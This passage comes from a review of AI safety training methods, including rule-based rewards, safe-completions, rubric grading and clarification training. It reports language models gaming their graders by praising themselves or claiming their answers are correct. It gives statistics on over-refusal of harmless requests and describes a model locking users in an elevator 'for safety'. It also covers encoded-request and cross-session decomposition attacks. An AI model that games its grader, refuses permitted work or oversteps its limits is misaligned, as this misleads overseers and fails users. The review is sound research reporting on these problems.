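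Reward models also did better with specific rules. Glaese and colleagues trained one to read a rule along with the conversation and predict whether the chatbot had broken it. They trained another on the same labels to predict only whether the conversation was unsafe. The model that read the rules rated a bad conversation worse than a good one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the other. With half the training data, its figure was 81%. The test was small, with 538 conversations.

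Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used a language model instead of human raters to judge harmlessness. They wrote 16 broad principles, one of which was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. For each pair of answers, they had the model choose one using a randomly drawn principle. They trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these choices, along with 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness.

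People who compared the chatbots found this one less harmful than Anthropic's earlier model, which had learned from human harmlessness labels, and it was almost never evasive. But the experiment changed the instructions as well as the judge. The earlier raters' instructions probably favoured evasion, while some of the new principles discouraged harsh or accusatory answers. Better instructions for human raters might have achieved part of the improvement.

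After too much training against the model's judgements, the chatbot became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative prompts. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues reduced these problems partly by rewording the principles. When the judging model reasoned before choosing, it nearly always gave one answer a probability close to 100%, so they also limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41 points, compared with 4.6 points for a 99% preference.

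### How rule-based rewards work

Mu and colleagues objected that broad principles leave the definition of "harmful" up to the judging model. Their rule-based rewards instead start from the detailed content and behaviour policies described earlier.

They broke these policies down into 21 propositions, yes-or-no statements about an answer such as "contains judgemental language" or "contains a short apology". Rules then sort answers into five classes according to which propositions are true. When a request calls for a firm refusal, the ideal answer apologises briefly, says that the model can't help and adds nothing else. A refusal that cites a policy has a minor fault of style, and one that criticises the user is unacceptable. The other two classes are for answers that don't follow from the conversation and answers with disallowed content.

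A grader model receives a description of the policy and some worked examples, and answers yes or no to each proposition. The reward uses the probability that the grader gives to "yes". Multiplying the relevant probabilities gives a score for each class, and rescaling makes the five scores add up to 1. The total reward is

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_helpful comes from a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness. Each φ is the probability of a proposition or a class, and each w is its weight. A firm refusal has 20 such terms.

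In one version, Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand and used only the classes. An ideal answer got 1 and an answer with a minor style fault got 1/3. Unacceptable and illogical answers got −1/3, and disallowed content got −1. The table applies these weights to three answers to a request for bomb-making instructions, assuming the grader is certain about each. The helpfulness rewards are invented.

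| Answer | Helpfulness reward | Rule score | Total | Total with rule score tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief apology and refusal | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Refusal that calls the request reprehensible | 1 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| The instructions | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The clean refusal scores highest, but the bomb instructions score above the judgemental refusal because their helpfulness reward is so much higher. Tripling the rule score puts all three answers in the right order. If the grader assigned a 90% probability to the clean refusal being "ideal" and 10% to it being "unacceptable", the refusal's rule score would fall from 1 to 0.87.

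In the main version, Mu and colleagues fitted the weights automatically. For every pair of answers where the policy ranks one above the other, they calculated a hinge loss:

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse answer) − R_total(better answer))

The loss is zero only if the better answer scores at least one point higher than the worse one. In the example, comparing the judgemental refusal with the instructions gives a loss of 1 + 1 − 0.67 = 1.33, which drops to zero when the rule score is tripled. In practice, fitting adjusts each weight separately.

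Fitting requires answers with a known ranking, which a language model can write. For a request that calls for a firm refusal, the researchers had a model produce one ideal refusal, two refusals with chosen faults and one answer with disallowed content. They generated similar sets for all of their roughly 6,700 safety prompts, though about 300 per category was enough. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to improve and test the grader's prompts.

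During reinforcement learning, the grader model scores each of the policy's answers against the rules and directly penalises refusals of harmless requests. The reward model in the failed first run with human data couldn't do this reliably because it had seen too few bad refusals.

### Rules compared with human safety data

The table repeats Mu and colleagues' earlier results for two large models and adds the model trained with rules. The first three rows come from the team's own blind judgements, and the other rows come from automatic judging of answers to unsafe WildChat prompts.

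| | Helpful-only | Human safety data | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of disallowed content | 93.6% | 100% | 97.3% |
| Harmless requests not refused | 98.1% | 84.7% | 97.0% |
| F1 score | 95.8 | 91.7 | 97.1 |
| WildChat answers safe: OpenAI's policy grader | 69.3% | 99.8% | 96.0% |
| WildChat answers safe: OpenAI's moderation model | 73.7% | 99.0% | 95.9% |
| WildChat answers safe: Llama Guard 2 | 85.7% | 98.8% | 95.2% |

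The rules reduced over-refusal from 15% to 3%. They also give a higher F1 score than human data (96.5 against 92) if the score uses the policy grader's WildChat figures for safety.

But the rule-trained model gave more unsafe answers. The policy grader found disallowed content in 4.0% of the model's WildChat answers, about 22 times the rate for the model trained on human data. The ratio was about four according to the other two judges. The scores don't measure how harmful those answers were.

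The signal detection formula gives a rough idea of whether the rules taught better judgement or only less caution. If the model with human safety data became less cautious until it was exactly as safe on WildChat as the rule-trained model, it would refuse about 1.5% of harmless requests by the policy grader's figures, or about 5.4% by either of the other judges' figures. The rule-trained model refuses 3%. The advantage of rules may therefore come largely from a better balance between safety and caution, and not from a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

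Developers can adjust that balance through the weights. In a version of the experiment with smaller models, multiplying the hand-set weights by ten made 98.6% of answers safe, with 12% over-refusal. Human data gave 99.3% and 25%, and the fitted weights gave 94.5% and 6%. (These figures correct for swapped headings in the paper's appendix.) Compared with human data, the larger weights lowered safety by less than one percentage point and roughly halved over-refusal.

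The rules also helped correct an over-cautious reward model. When Mu and colleagues added them to the smaller model trained with human safety data, over-refusal fell from 25% to 8%, but the share of safe answers also fell, from 99.3% to 96.2%. They report that rules also improved a model trained on outdated safety data, although the paper's text and appendix differ on whether safety or over-refusal improved more.

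Much of this evidence relies on the policy grader, which also supplied the training reward. The smaller models' results come entirely from it, so a model that had learned to fool the grader could look safer than it was. The larger models' results are more reassuring. Human evaluators confirmed them, though these evaluators were members of the research team. On WildChat, the policy grader rated the rule-trained model about as highly as did two judges that had not supplied the training reward. If the model had been exploiting the policy grader, that grader would probably have rated it higher than the other two did. One of those two, OpenAI's moderation model, was not fully independent because it had helped to select the training data.

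A good grader was essential. The smallest grader averaged 44% accuracy on the propositions, which is worse than guessing, while successively larger graders averaged 68%, 75% and 94%. Training with smaller graders led to more over-refusal, so a developer who uses a small grader to save money may bring back the problem the rules were meant to fix.

Rules did save human labels. The smaller model refused 28% of harmless requests when it was trained on only 518 human-rated answers, and 6% when it was trained with rules. Different people labelled the two sets, so this isn't a direct comparison. A count of labels also leaves out the skilled work of writing the propositions and repeatedly testing and revising the grader's prompts.

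OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that the company has used the method since the launch of GPT-4.

### Teaching the model the policy itself

A model trained with rule-based rewards has to infer the policy from its scores, just as one trained on raters' choices has to infer it from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method, used for the company's o-series reasoning models, that instead teaches the model the text of the policy.

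OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It puts the relevant part of the safety policy into the system prompt, and the model reasons about the policy before answering. A reward model that is also given the policy filters out poor results. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so the model learns to recall the policy when it isn't in the prompt. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model to score its answers.

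In one example, a user asks in encoded text how to take payments that the police can't trace, and asks for a reply that doesn't reveal the decoded message. OpenAI's o1 decodes the request in its reasoning, checks it against the policy and refuses. o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

However, o1 differed from GPT-4o in more than its safety training. It could also reason at length before answering, and this alone might help it recognize a disguised request. The comparison therefore shows that the system as a whole worked, but not how much the policy text contributed. The method still depends on a grader, because the reward model selects the examples and supplies the final reward.

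### Which rules should the grader apply?

A longer list of rules covers more cases, but most of the rules will be irrelevant to any given answer. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to choose the relevant ones automatically in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*. They had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. A language model scored pairs of answers against all 100. For each pair, the researchers picked the five rules on which the two answers' scores differed most, with a bonus for rules related to the prompt. They then trained a small model to predict which five rules to use, and labelled the answer with the higher average score as preferred.

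A reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons labelled this way scored 95.1 on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Labelling with all 100 rules gave 93.9, and labelling with five rules chosen at random for each pair, much as Constitutional AI chooses its principles, gave 93.3.

The reward model with the higher score was also more cautious. On harmless prompts that a model should answer, it chose correctly 93.2% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the reward model whose labels used all the rules. The overall score partly obscures this difference because a refusal is the right choice in 490 of the benchmark's 740 comparisons. If the two kinds of comparison counted equally, the lead over the all-rules model would shrink from 1.2 points to about 0.3.

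Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they used rules to relabel 5,000 comparisons from Anthropic's hh-rlhf. Their labels gave a better overall safety score than the original human labels, 93.7 against 91.2, but did worse on harmless prompts, at 89.6% against 94.0%. In this case, the rules produced a more cautious reward model than the raters did.

### Rubrics for open-ended answers

Rule-based rewards apply the same few propositions to every request of a given type. Rubric rewards have separate criteria for each prompt, so they can cover subjects such as medicine and science. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents them as a generalisation of automatic checks, since a rubric with one criterion, "matches the known answer", is the same as checking the answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that supplement such checks by penalising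 faulty steps in a mathematical argument even when the final answer is right.

A model can exploit a rubric when the grader gives credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or when the rubric omits something that matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured both problems by training a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three models more capable than either grader then checked the grading.

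Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the model had just started to receive credit for. With the weak grader, the share of this new credit that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, only implied what was required, or made a related but different claim. For example, a criterion might require an answer to name a drug and explain why it is dangerous, and the grader might give full credit for the name alone. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but the proportion of each kind was similar.

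Even with the stronger grader, training the medical model on the rubrics didn't make its answers better overall. The three checkers compared the trained model with the same model before training. They preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78% when they judged overall quality without them. Training had made the answers more complete, but also much longer, less relevant and less accurate.

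The rubrics' design probably contributed to this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. It is easier to list what a medical answer should mention than every way it could mislead. However, the result is a correlation. The judges of overall quality were also language models, and they may have rated long answers lower than patients or doctors would.

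### How a model finds a grader's weak points

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance what a grader wrongly rewards. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore deliberately introduced a known weakness. They added half a point to the reward whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, praise for itself or a certain layout. They could then track the original score and the bonus separately.

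A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation tended to start sooner when the feature was already common in good answers. In the runs on following instructions, the favoured words appeared slightly more often in successful answers, and the model began exploiting them at step 116. Self-praise appeared less often in successful answers, and the model didn't begin exploiting it until step 478, so a short trial could easily have missed the problem.

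Exploitation also made the model less capable. Before training, it scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Its score rose to 47.4 after training without a planted weakness, but fell to 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

Self-praise also raises scores from graders that nobody has tampered with. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models that earned rubric credit by stating that their answers were correct or met the criteria. When another model regraded such answers under instructions not to reward these claims on their own, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. In one training run, all eight answers to a prompt received full marks in 41% of cases, so the rubric scores no longer distinguished the better answers from the worse ones in those cases.

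### Can developers make rubrics harder to exploit?

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rubric Dropout* that ordinary rubric training over-optimises in the same way as training on a learned reward model. The cheap grader's score for an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions kept rising, while the score from a stronger judge, which cost about 20 times as much, peaked at around step 240 and then fell. To counter this, they ignored a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They scored all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria, so the scores remained comparable.

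Dropping criteria raised the average score given by the stronger judge late in training from 28.2% to as much as 30.1% on medical questions, and from 50.4% to 57.4% on scientific ones. But the best score during training hardly changed, and on scientific questions the model still lost 16 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 when no criteria were dropped. The method therefore slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. A developer who could afford the stronger judge might do about as well by stopping training when the score peaks.

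Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria reward a tidy layout and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which improved the results further.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to decide when to stop training without an outside judge. The researchers had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability the same model assigned to those answers without the rubric. The difference in probability shrinks when the model learns what the rubric requires. It stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the point where the three checkers' scores peaked, while the weak grader's score was still rising.

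These methods don't fix omissions in the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before reinforcement learning begins, and developers could combine this with changes during training. A stronger grader would also help, and much better ones than GPT-4o mini are available as of late 2026. But even an excellent grader can't deduct points for a fault the rubric doesn't mention unless the grader's instructions allow it.

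### Which tasks suit explicit rules?

Rules work well for requirements that a grader can check by reading the answer alone. In the tests by Mu and colleagues, the largest grader recognised threatening or insulting language more than 99% of the time and a statement of refusal 98% of the time. It was right only 83% of the time about whether an answer was complete and accurate, a judgement that also requires knowledge of the subject.

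Firm refusals suit written rules especially well because the ideal answer is short and the rules penalise anything extra. A model can't raise its score by adding facts, disclaimers or praise for itself, as it can with a medical rubric. A long, helpful answer has no such limit. OpenAI similarly suggests that rules could forbid slang in an essay while human feedback judges whether the essay is coherent. Experiments by Mu and colleagues support this division of labour. When they dropped the helpfulness reward on safety prompts and used only the rules, over-refusal rose from about 6% to 9%.

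Rules are also useful when a policy changes often. Developers can edit a proposition and regrade every answer at once, though they still have to retrain the model. Old human labels may be useless under the new policy. OpenAI warns that moving safety checks from people to models reduces human oversight and could amplify the grader's biases, and recommends considering a combination of the two.

Some harms appear only across many answers. Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, and a rater could tell whether a particular reply broke it. Yet after reinforcement learning, Sparrow's average bias score on ambiguous questions about social groups rose from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 means always choosing the stereotype. Glaese and colleagues trace much of this to the model becoming less willing to say that it didn't know. A rater or grader scoring one conversation doesn't have the statistics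 needed to find such a pattern.

A grader also can't supply a policy that the developers haven't decided on. It can check that a refusal of the medication question is brief and polite, but the developers must first decide whether the model should refuse that question.

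## What should a model learn to do when the request itself is ambiguous?

A model that can only comply or refuse has to guess why the user is asking, and for a dual-use request the guess often depends on small details of wording. The model can avoid some of this guessing by giving whatever help would be safe no matter who is asking. OpenAI's experiments suggest this makes models safer and more useful. A model can also ask the user what they mean. Researchers have trained models to ask better questions, but mostly with simulated users who tell the truth.

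### The same information, given or withheld

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's o3 two versions of a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance. Both versions asked for the same information. The model fully answered the version that read like an engineering problem, but gave a one-sentence refusal to the version that asked more directly how to do it. OpenAI had trained o3 to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse, and a change of wording reversed its decision.

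Neither refusing nor fully answering an ambiguous question about explosives suits everyone who might ask it. A refusal doesn't help a licensed fireworks display operator, while a full answer could help someone build a bomb. Making the model stricter or more lenient only changes which mistake is more common. People with bad intentions can also reword a request until it sounds innocent.

GPT-5, by contrast, declined to give the specifications when asked the engineering version, but it pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier. OpenAI had trained it with safe-completion, a method that evaluates the content of the answer instead of the apparent intent behind the request.

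### How safe-completion training works

The method begins like deliberative alignment, with a model reasoning about the text of the safety policy. From these examples, the model learns to choose between three kinds of response:

- A direct answer, if the request is harmless.
- A safe completion, which gives general guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the content but doesn't forbid it.
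- A refusal with a brief reason and a constructive alternative, if even partial help would be unsafe.

Reinforcement learning then gives each answer a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. An answer that follows the policy gets s = 1, a severe violation gets 0, and a minor one gets something in between. The helpfulness score is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal well and offers useful alternatives. The reward is

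r = h · s

The table applies this to three answers to the medication question, with invented scores.

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| General guidance | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

General guidance receives more than three times as much reward as either alternative. Under the formula for a perfect optimiser, training at β = 10 would multiply the odds of the model giving general guidance rather than a bare refusal by about 105.

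Multiplying the scores also prevents helpfulness from compensating for a severe violation, because an answer with s = 0 gets zero reward however helpful it is. OpenAI's earlier rule-based rewards added the two scores, so very helpful bomb-making instructions could outscore a judgemental refusal.

Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within strict safety constraints, but for intermediate scores the formula lets a gain in helpfulness offset a loss in safety. If the model adds detail to its general guidance and raises the helpfulness score h from 0.7 to 0.85, the reward still rises as long as the safety score s stays above 0.78. How strict the training is therefore depends on how quickly the grader lowers s as an answer becomes more detailed.

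OpenAI also had to rewrite its policy on illegal activity, which had been based on whether the user seemed to want advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new policy is based on whether the answer would make harm materially easier, so it permits a broad overview of how car thieves work but not a usable procedure. The model should still refuse otherwise permitted information if the user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building.

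### Did it make models safer?

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users, two-thirds of them about illegal activity. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious and graded four answers to it.

In the controlled comparison, the researchers trained two models that differed only in the type of safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal activity. On a scale from 1 to 4, its safe answers were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts and more than one point more helpful on malicious ones.

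The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and it was more helpful in all three groups of prompts. But the two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from safe-completions.

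The helpfulness scores favour the new method in two ways. First, the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, safety advice 2 and a useful alternative 3, so it rewards the same behaviour that the training rewarded. Second, the average includes only safe answers. If a refusal-trained model answers a dual-use question in full and the grader calls the answer unsafe, that answer is excluded from the average, however helpful it may be.

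As a more independent check, human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model had written each answer.

| | Refusal training | Safe-completion |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: answers judged safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: answers judged safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

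The remaining unsafe answers were also less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so its share was not lower merely because it added mild violations. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training left the rate of unsafe answers to these prompts unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point.

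OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account for general readers, reports that the company used safe-completion training for both the reasoning and chat versions of GPT-5. But the training didn't carry over well to prompts that combined images and text. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) found that models in the GPT-5 family gave safe completions to such prompts only 7.9% of the time on average. The larger models tended to comply or refuse instead.

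*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) wrote benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task, keeping the subject and level of detail constant, and then paraphrased the dual-use versions. Models often behaved differently after small changes in wording, and average safety scores can hide this.

### Rewarding the reasoning separately

A reasoning model could consider several readings of a request before choosing a response. Kim and Kumar found that safety reasoning often only confirms a decision already made, so they trained a small model called SEAR to explore more. On harmful prompts, they rewarded it for exploring the harmful reading in its reasoning, up to a cap, and for giving a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, they rewarded helpful answers.

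The researchers expect the model to find benign readings, even though the reward doesn't explicitly cover them, because working out what a harmful use would look like should make it better at recognising requests that don't involve one.

The first version combined the two rewards into one score for the whole output. The reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Scoring the reasoning and the answer separately solved this problem.

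SEAR scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety under attack and willingness to answer ambiguous but harmless prompts. The same starting model scored 0.892 when trained only on the safety of its answers, and 0.910 when trained with the combined reward. The measure is a quadratic mean, so a model that does well on only one of the two can still get a substantial score. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, but it would score 0 on the F1 measure that OpenAI used for its rule-based rewards.

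The model has only 1.5 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would help a much larger one. The method could also make monitoring harder, because harmful-looking reasoning would no longer be a reliable warning sign.

### Do models ask when a request is unclear?

*A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models* (Gupta, 2026) tested how often models over-comply, meaning that they give a substantive answer when they should ask for clarification, refuse or defer. Four models, from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, received 400 underspecified, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical prompts, each with and without an instruction to seek clarification. They over-complied 58.0% to 98.8% of the time, and the instruction reduced over-compliance only for GPT-4.1-mini.

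Gupta first reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had a distinctive fault, a "refusal cascade" on ambiguous prompts. A revised analysis, which gave each prompt its own session and repeated the test three times, showed that the cascade came from running the prompts one after another in the same thread. Over-compliance was still widespread in the revision, but the 58.0% to 98.8% range comes from the original analysis, so it is less reliable than the general finding.

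More detailed instructions may not help much either. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested several detailed system prompts, including some that told the model to ask one question if missing context could change the safe response. The prompts mainly changed how readily models refused and had less effect on how well they distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones.

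Ordinary preference training does little to reward models for asking clarifying questions. A rater who compares single replies sees a question next to a finished answer, but not the better answer that the question might have led to. Michael Zhang and colleagues addressed this by simulating users' next replies and preferring the questions that led to the right answer.

### Training models to ask

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach small models when to ask for clarification and what to ask. One part of the reward measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer. Another part adds 0.3 points when the model asks about an ambiguous question, and subtracts 0.3 when it fails to do so or asks about a clear question.

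On questions about financial tables, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to decide when to ask for clarification did so on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. A similar model that could choose whether to ask, but lacked this training, asked more often on clear questions (41%) than on ambiguous ones (33%). Only 16% of the questions in the dataset were ambiguous, however, so about 60% of the trained model's requests for clarification would be unnecessary.

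The training also needs labels marking which questions are ambiguous, so people must decide this in advance. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) points out that a request may be ambiguous to one user and clear to another.

Agents have more opportunities to misunderstand, because a gap in the instructions may become apparent only after they start work. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each of 300 software and database tasks. Agents could ask a simulated human for the missing information. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved within three attempts.

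| Model | Database, full information | Database, had to ask | Software, full information | Software, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

Among the leading models of spring 2026, the GPT models usually didn't detect the gaps in the instructions. Claude more often identified that it was stuck, but sometimes submitted an answer anyway. The newer GPT-5.5 did much better on software, solving 32% of the tasks when it had to ask. The tasks are also stricter than ordinary work, because an agent can't succeed without filling every gap.

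Trinh and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter model. It gained 0.3 points for each relevant question, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final bonus for the share of gaps it found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on databases also helped with software, and vice versa. Even without the bonus, a question earns positive reward on average if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. A busy colleague might prefer that the model ask only when that chance is higher.

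A model should also learn to ask questions that users can answer. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write questions for a coding agent. The agent fixed 22.4% of incomplete bug reports without asking questions and 41.6% when it had the full report. With the trained model's questions it fixed 36.8%, about the same as with GPT-5's questions (35.6%), though the trained model asked 3.0 questions per report and GPT-5 asked 5.1. When the trained model was no longer rewarded for asking questions that users could answer, the agent's success rate fell to 24.4%, little better than without asking.

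Most of this work used simulated users, but some of the results also hold with people. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, hid details from image descriptions and rewarded a model for recovering them by asking questions. In a preregistered study, 76 people used the trained model to reproduce reference images. Their images matched the references more closely than with the untrained model, and they answered fewer questions.

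### Can a question reveal bad intent?

In all these experiments, the user wants the model to know the truth. Pranav M R and colleagues define the value of a question as

(expected value of the best response after hearing the reply) − (expected value of the best response now)

Suppose 90% of the people who ask the medication question are nurses and 10% are in danger. The values below are invented.

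| Response | Value for a nurse | Value for a person in danger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail | 1 | −4 | 0.5 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.58 |
| Offer of support | 0.1 | 1 | 0.19 |

If the model doesn't ask, its best option is to give general guidance, which has an average value of 0.58. If it asks and everyone answers honestly, it can give nurses full detail and offer the others support, which raises the average to 1. The benefit of asking is then 0.42, minus the inconvenience of answering.

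If everyone claims to be a nurse, the reply contains no information and asking is useless. A model that treats the replies as true does worse than one that never asks, because it gives everyone full detail and the average falls to 0.5. Asking therefore helps most when the user has left something out, and least when the user is hiding their purpose.

*Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests how models respond when users follow up after an unhelpful answer. It separates users who explain a legitimate purpose from those who only complain that the model is too cautious. An explanation is at least weak evidence of the user's purpose, though the model usually can't check it. A model that gives in to a complaint is yielding to pressure, because the complaint is no evidence of that purpose. Vetting users separately, as Anthropic does for access to Mythos, provides information beyond what they type in the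 conversation.

### Harm assembled from safe answers

Safe-completion training scores one answer at a time, but a user can split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions and combine the answers. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) calls this danger "compositional safety risk". It found that larger models can be more harmful when someone uses them this way, even though their policies allow each answer.

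Refusal training has the same weakness, because it also judges requests individually. Safe completions could make this weakness worse where a model now gives partial help with requests it used to refuse, and reduce it where the model used to answer in full. Yuan and colleagues graded each answer separately, so their comparisons don't show which effect is larger. Lowering s for every answer that might contribute to something harmful would make the model useless for much of science and engineering. Monitoring a user's activity across conversations is a more direct defence, though someone can evade it by using several accounts.

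### When the safety score is wrong

Because the reward multiplies h by s, an error in the safety score distorts the reward for any answer, including answers to harmless requests. In the earlier example, general guidance earned 0.67, so a fully helpful answer earns more only if its safety score is above about 0.67. Suppose a nurse's question is harmless and a fully detailed answer deserves s = 1. If the grader marks down any mention of doses and gives that answer 0.6, training will favour the vaguer one. If full detail is dangerous and deserves 0.2 but the grader gives it 0.7, training will favour full detail.

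Rating an answer too low may do less damage here than under refusal training, because the nurse still gets some help. But the error is harder to find because over-refusal benchmarks count only refusals, not polite, vague answers. A model could therefore become less useful while its measured over-refusal rate falls.

Graders also seem less reliable at judging harm than at spotting refusals. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two graders from different model families. They largely agreed on how often models refused harmless requests, but differed substantially on how often models complied harmfully. A developer who uses only one grader would train the model on that grader's idea of harm, and testing the finished model with the same grader wouldn't reveal any mistakes in that idea.

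## Can the rules be made precise enough?

A developer who replaces raters with a written policy still needs someone or something to interpret it. The people who write the policy and the model that applies it now make the judgements that vague labelling instructions left to raters. Better wording can make interpreters agree much more often, but they may still agree on a reading the developer didn't intend.

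In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 that it was operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. A couple asked to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, and GPT-4 locked them in the elevator to keep them safe. After hearing that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm than good. GPT-4 applied the same law both times, first to the risk of infection and then to the harm of confinement.

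### How often do interpreters disagree?

He et al. took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 and reworded each as a requirement for a single answer. Five open models then judged whether answers in real WildChat conversations met each requirement. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of them, this happened in over 85% of conversations. One concerned the right to equality, and the other required an answer to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

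The researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y. D is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they split evenly between two verdicts. With five interpreters, D is 0.72 if one dissents and 0.97 if they split three to two. With twelve, D is 0.41 if one dissents.

Some of the disagreement probably arose because the rules had little to do with the conversations. If a user asks for a cake recipe, one judge may decide that the recipe breaks the equality rule because it doesn't mention equality, while another passes it because it contains nothing discriminatory. He et al. note that Constitutional AI has no explicit step for checking whether a rule applies. Adding that step might remove many disputes without making any rule more precise.

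### Two ways to get more agreement

He et al. first kept the rules unchanged and told the models how to interpret them, using twelve methods adapted from American law. These included reading a rule narrowly, according to its literal text, and reading it broadly, according to its purpose. They tested the methods on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules the models had disagreed about most. Disagreement was usually at or near its highest when the models were given no method.

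Many of the methods helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. Without guidance, all five models tended to read rules broadly, though most read a ban on offending non-western traditions narrowly. A developer could therefore change how the policy is applied just by switching grader models.

The second approach was to rewrite the rules. A small model received examples that had caused disagreement and proposed ten new versions of a rule. The researchers kept the version with the lowest average entropy and repeated the process until the gains became small. They also trained the small model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for agreement among interpreters and for staying close to the original wording. The table shows the best revisions of five rules, some shortened, with their average entropy over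 the 5,000 conversations.

| Original: the answer must... | Entropy | Revised: the answer must... | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |
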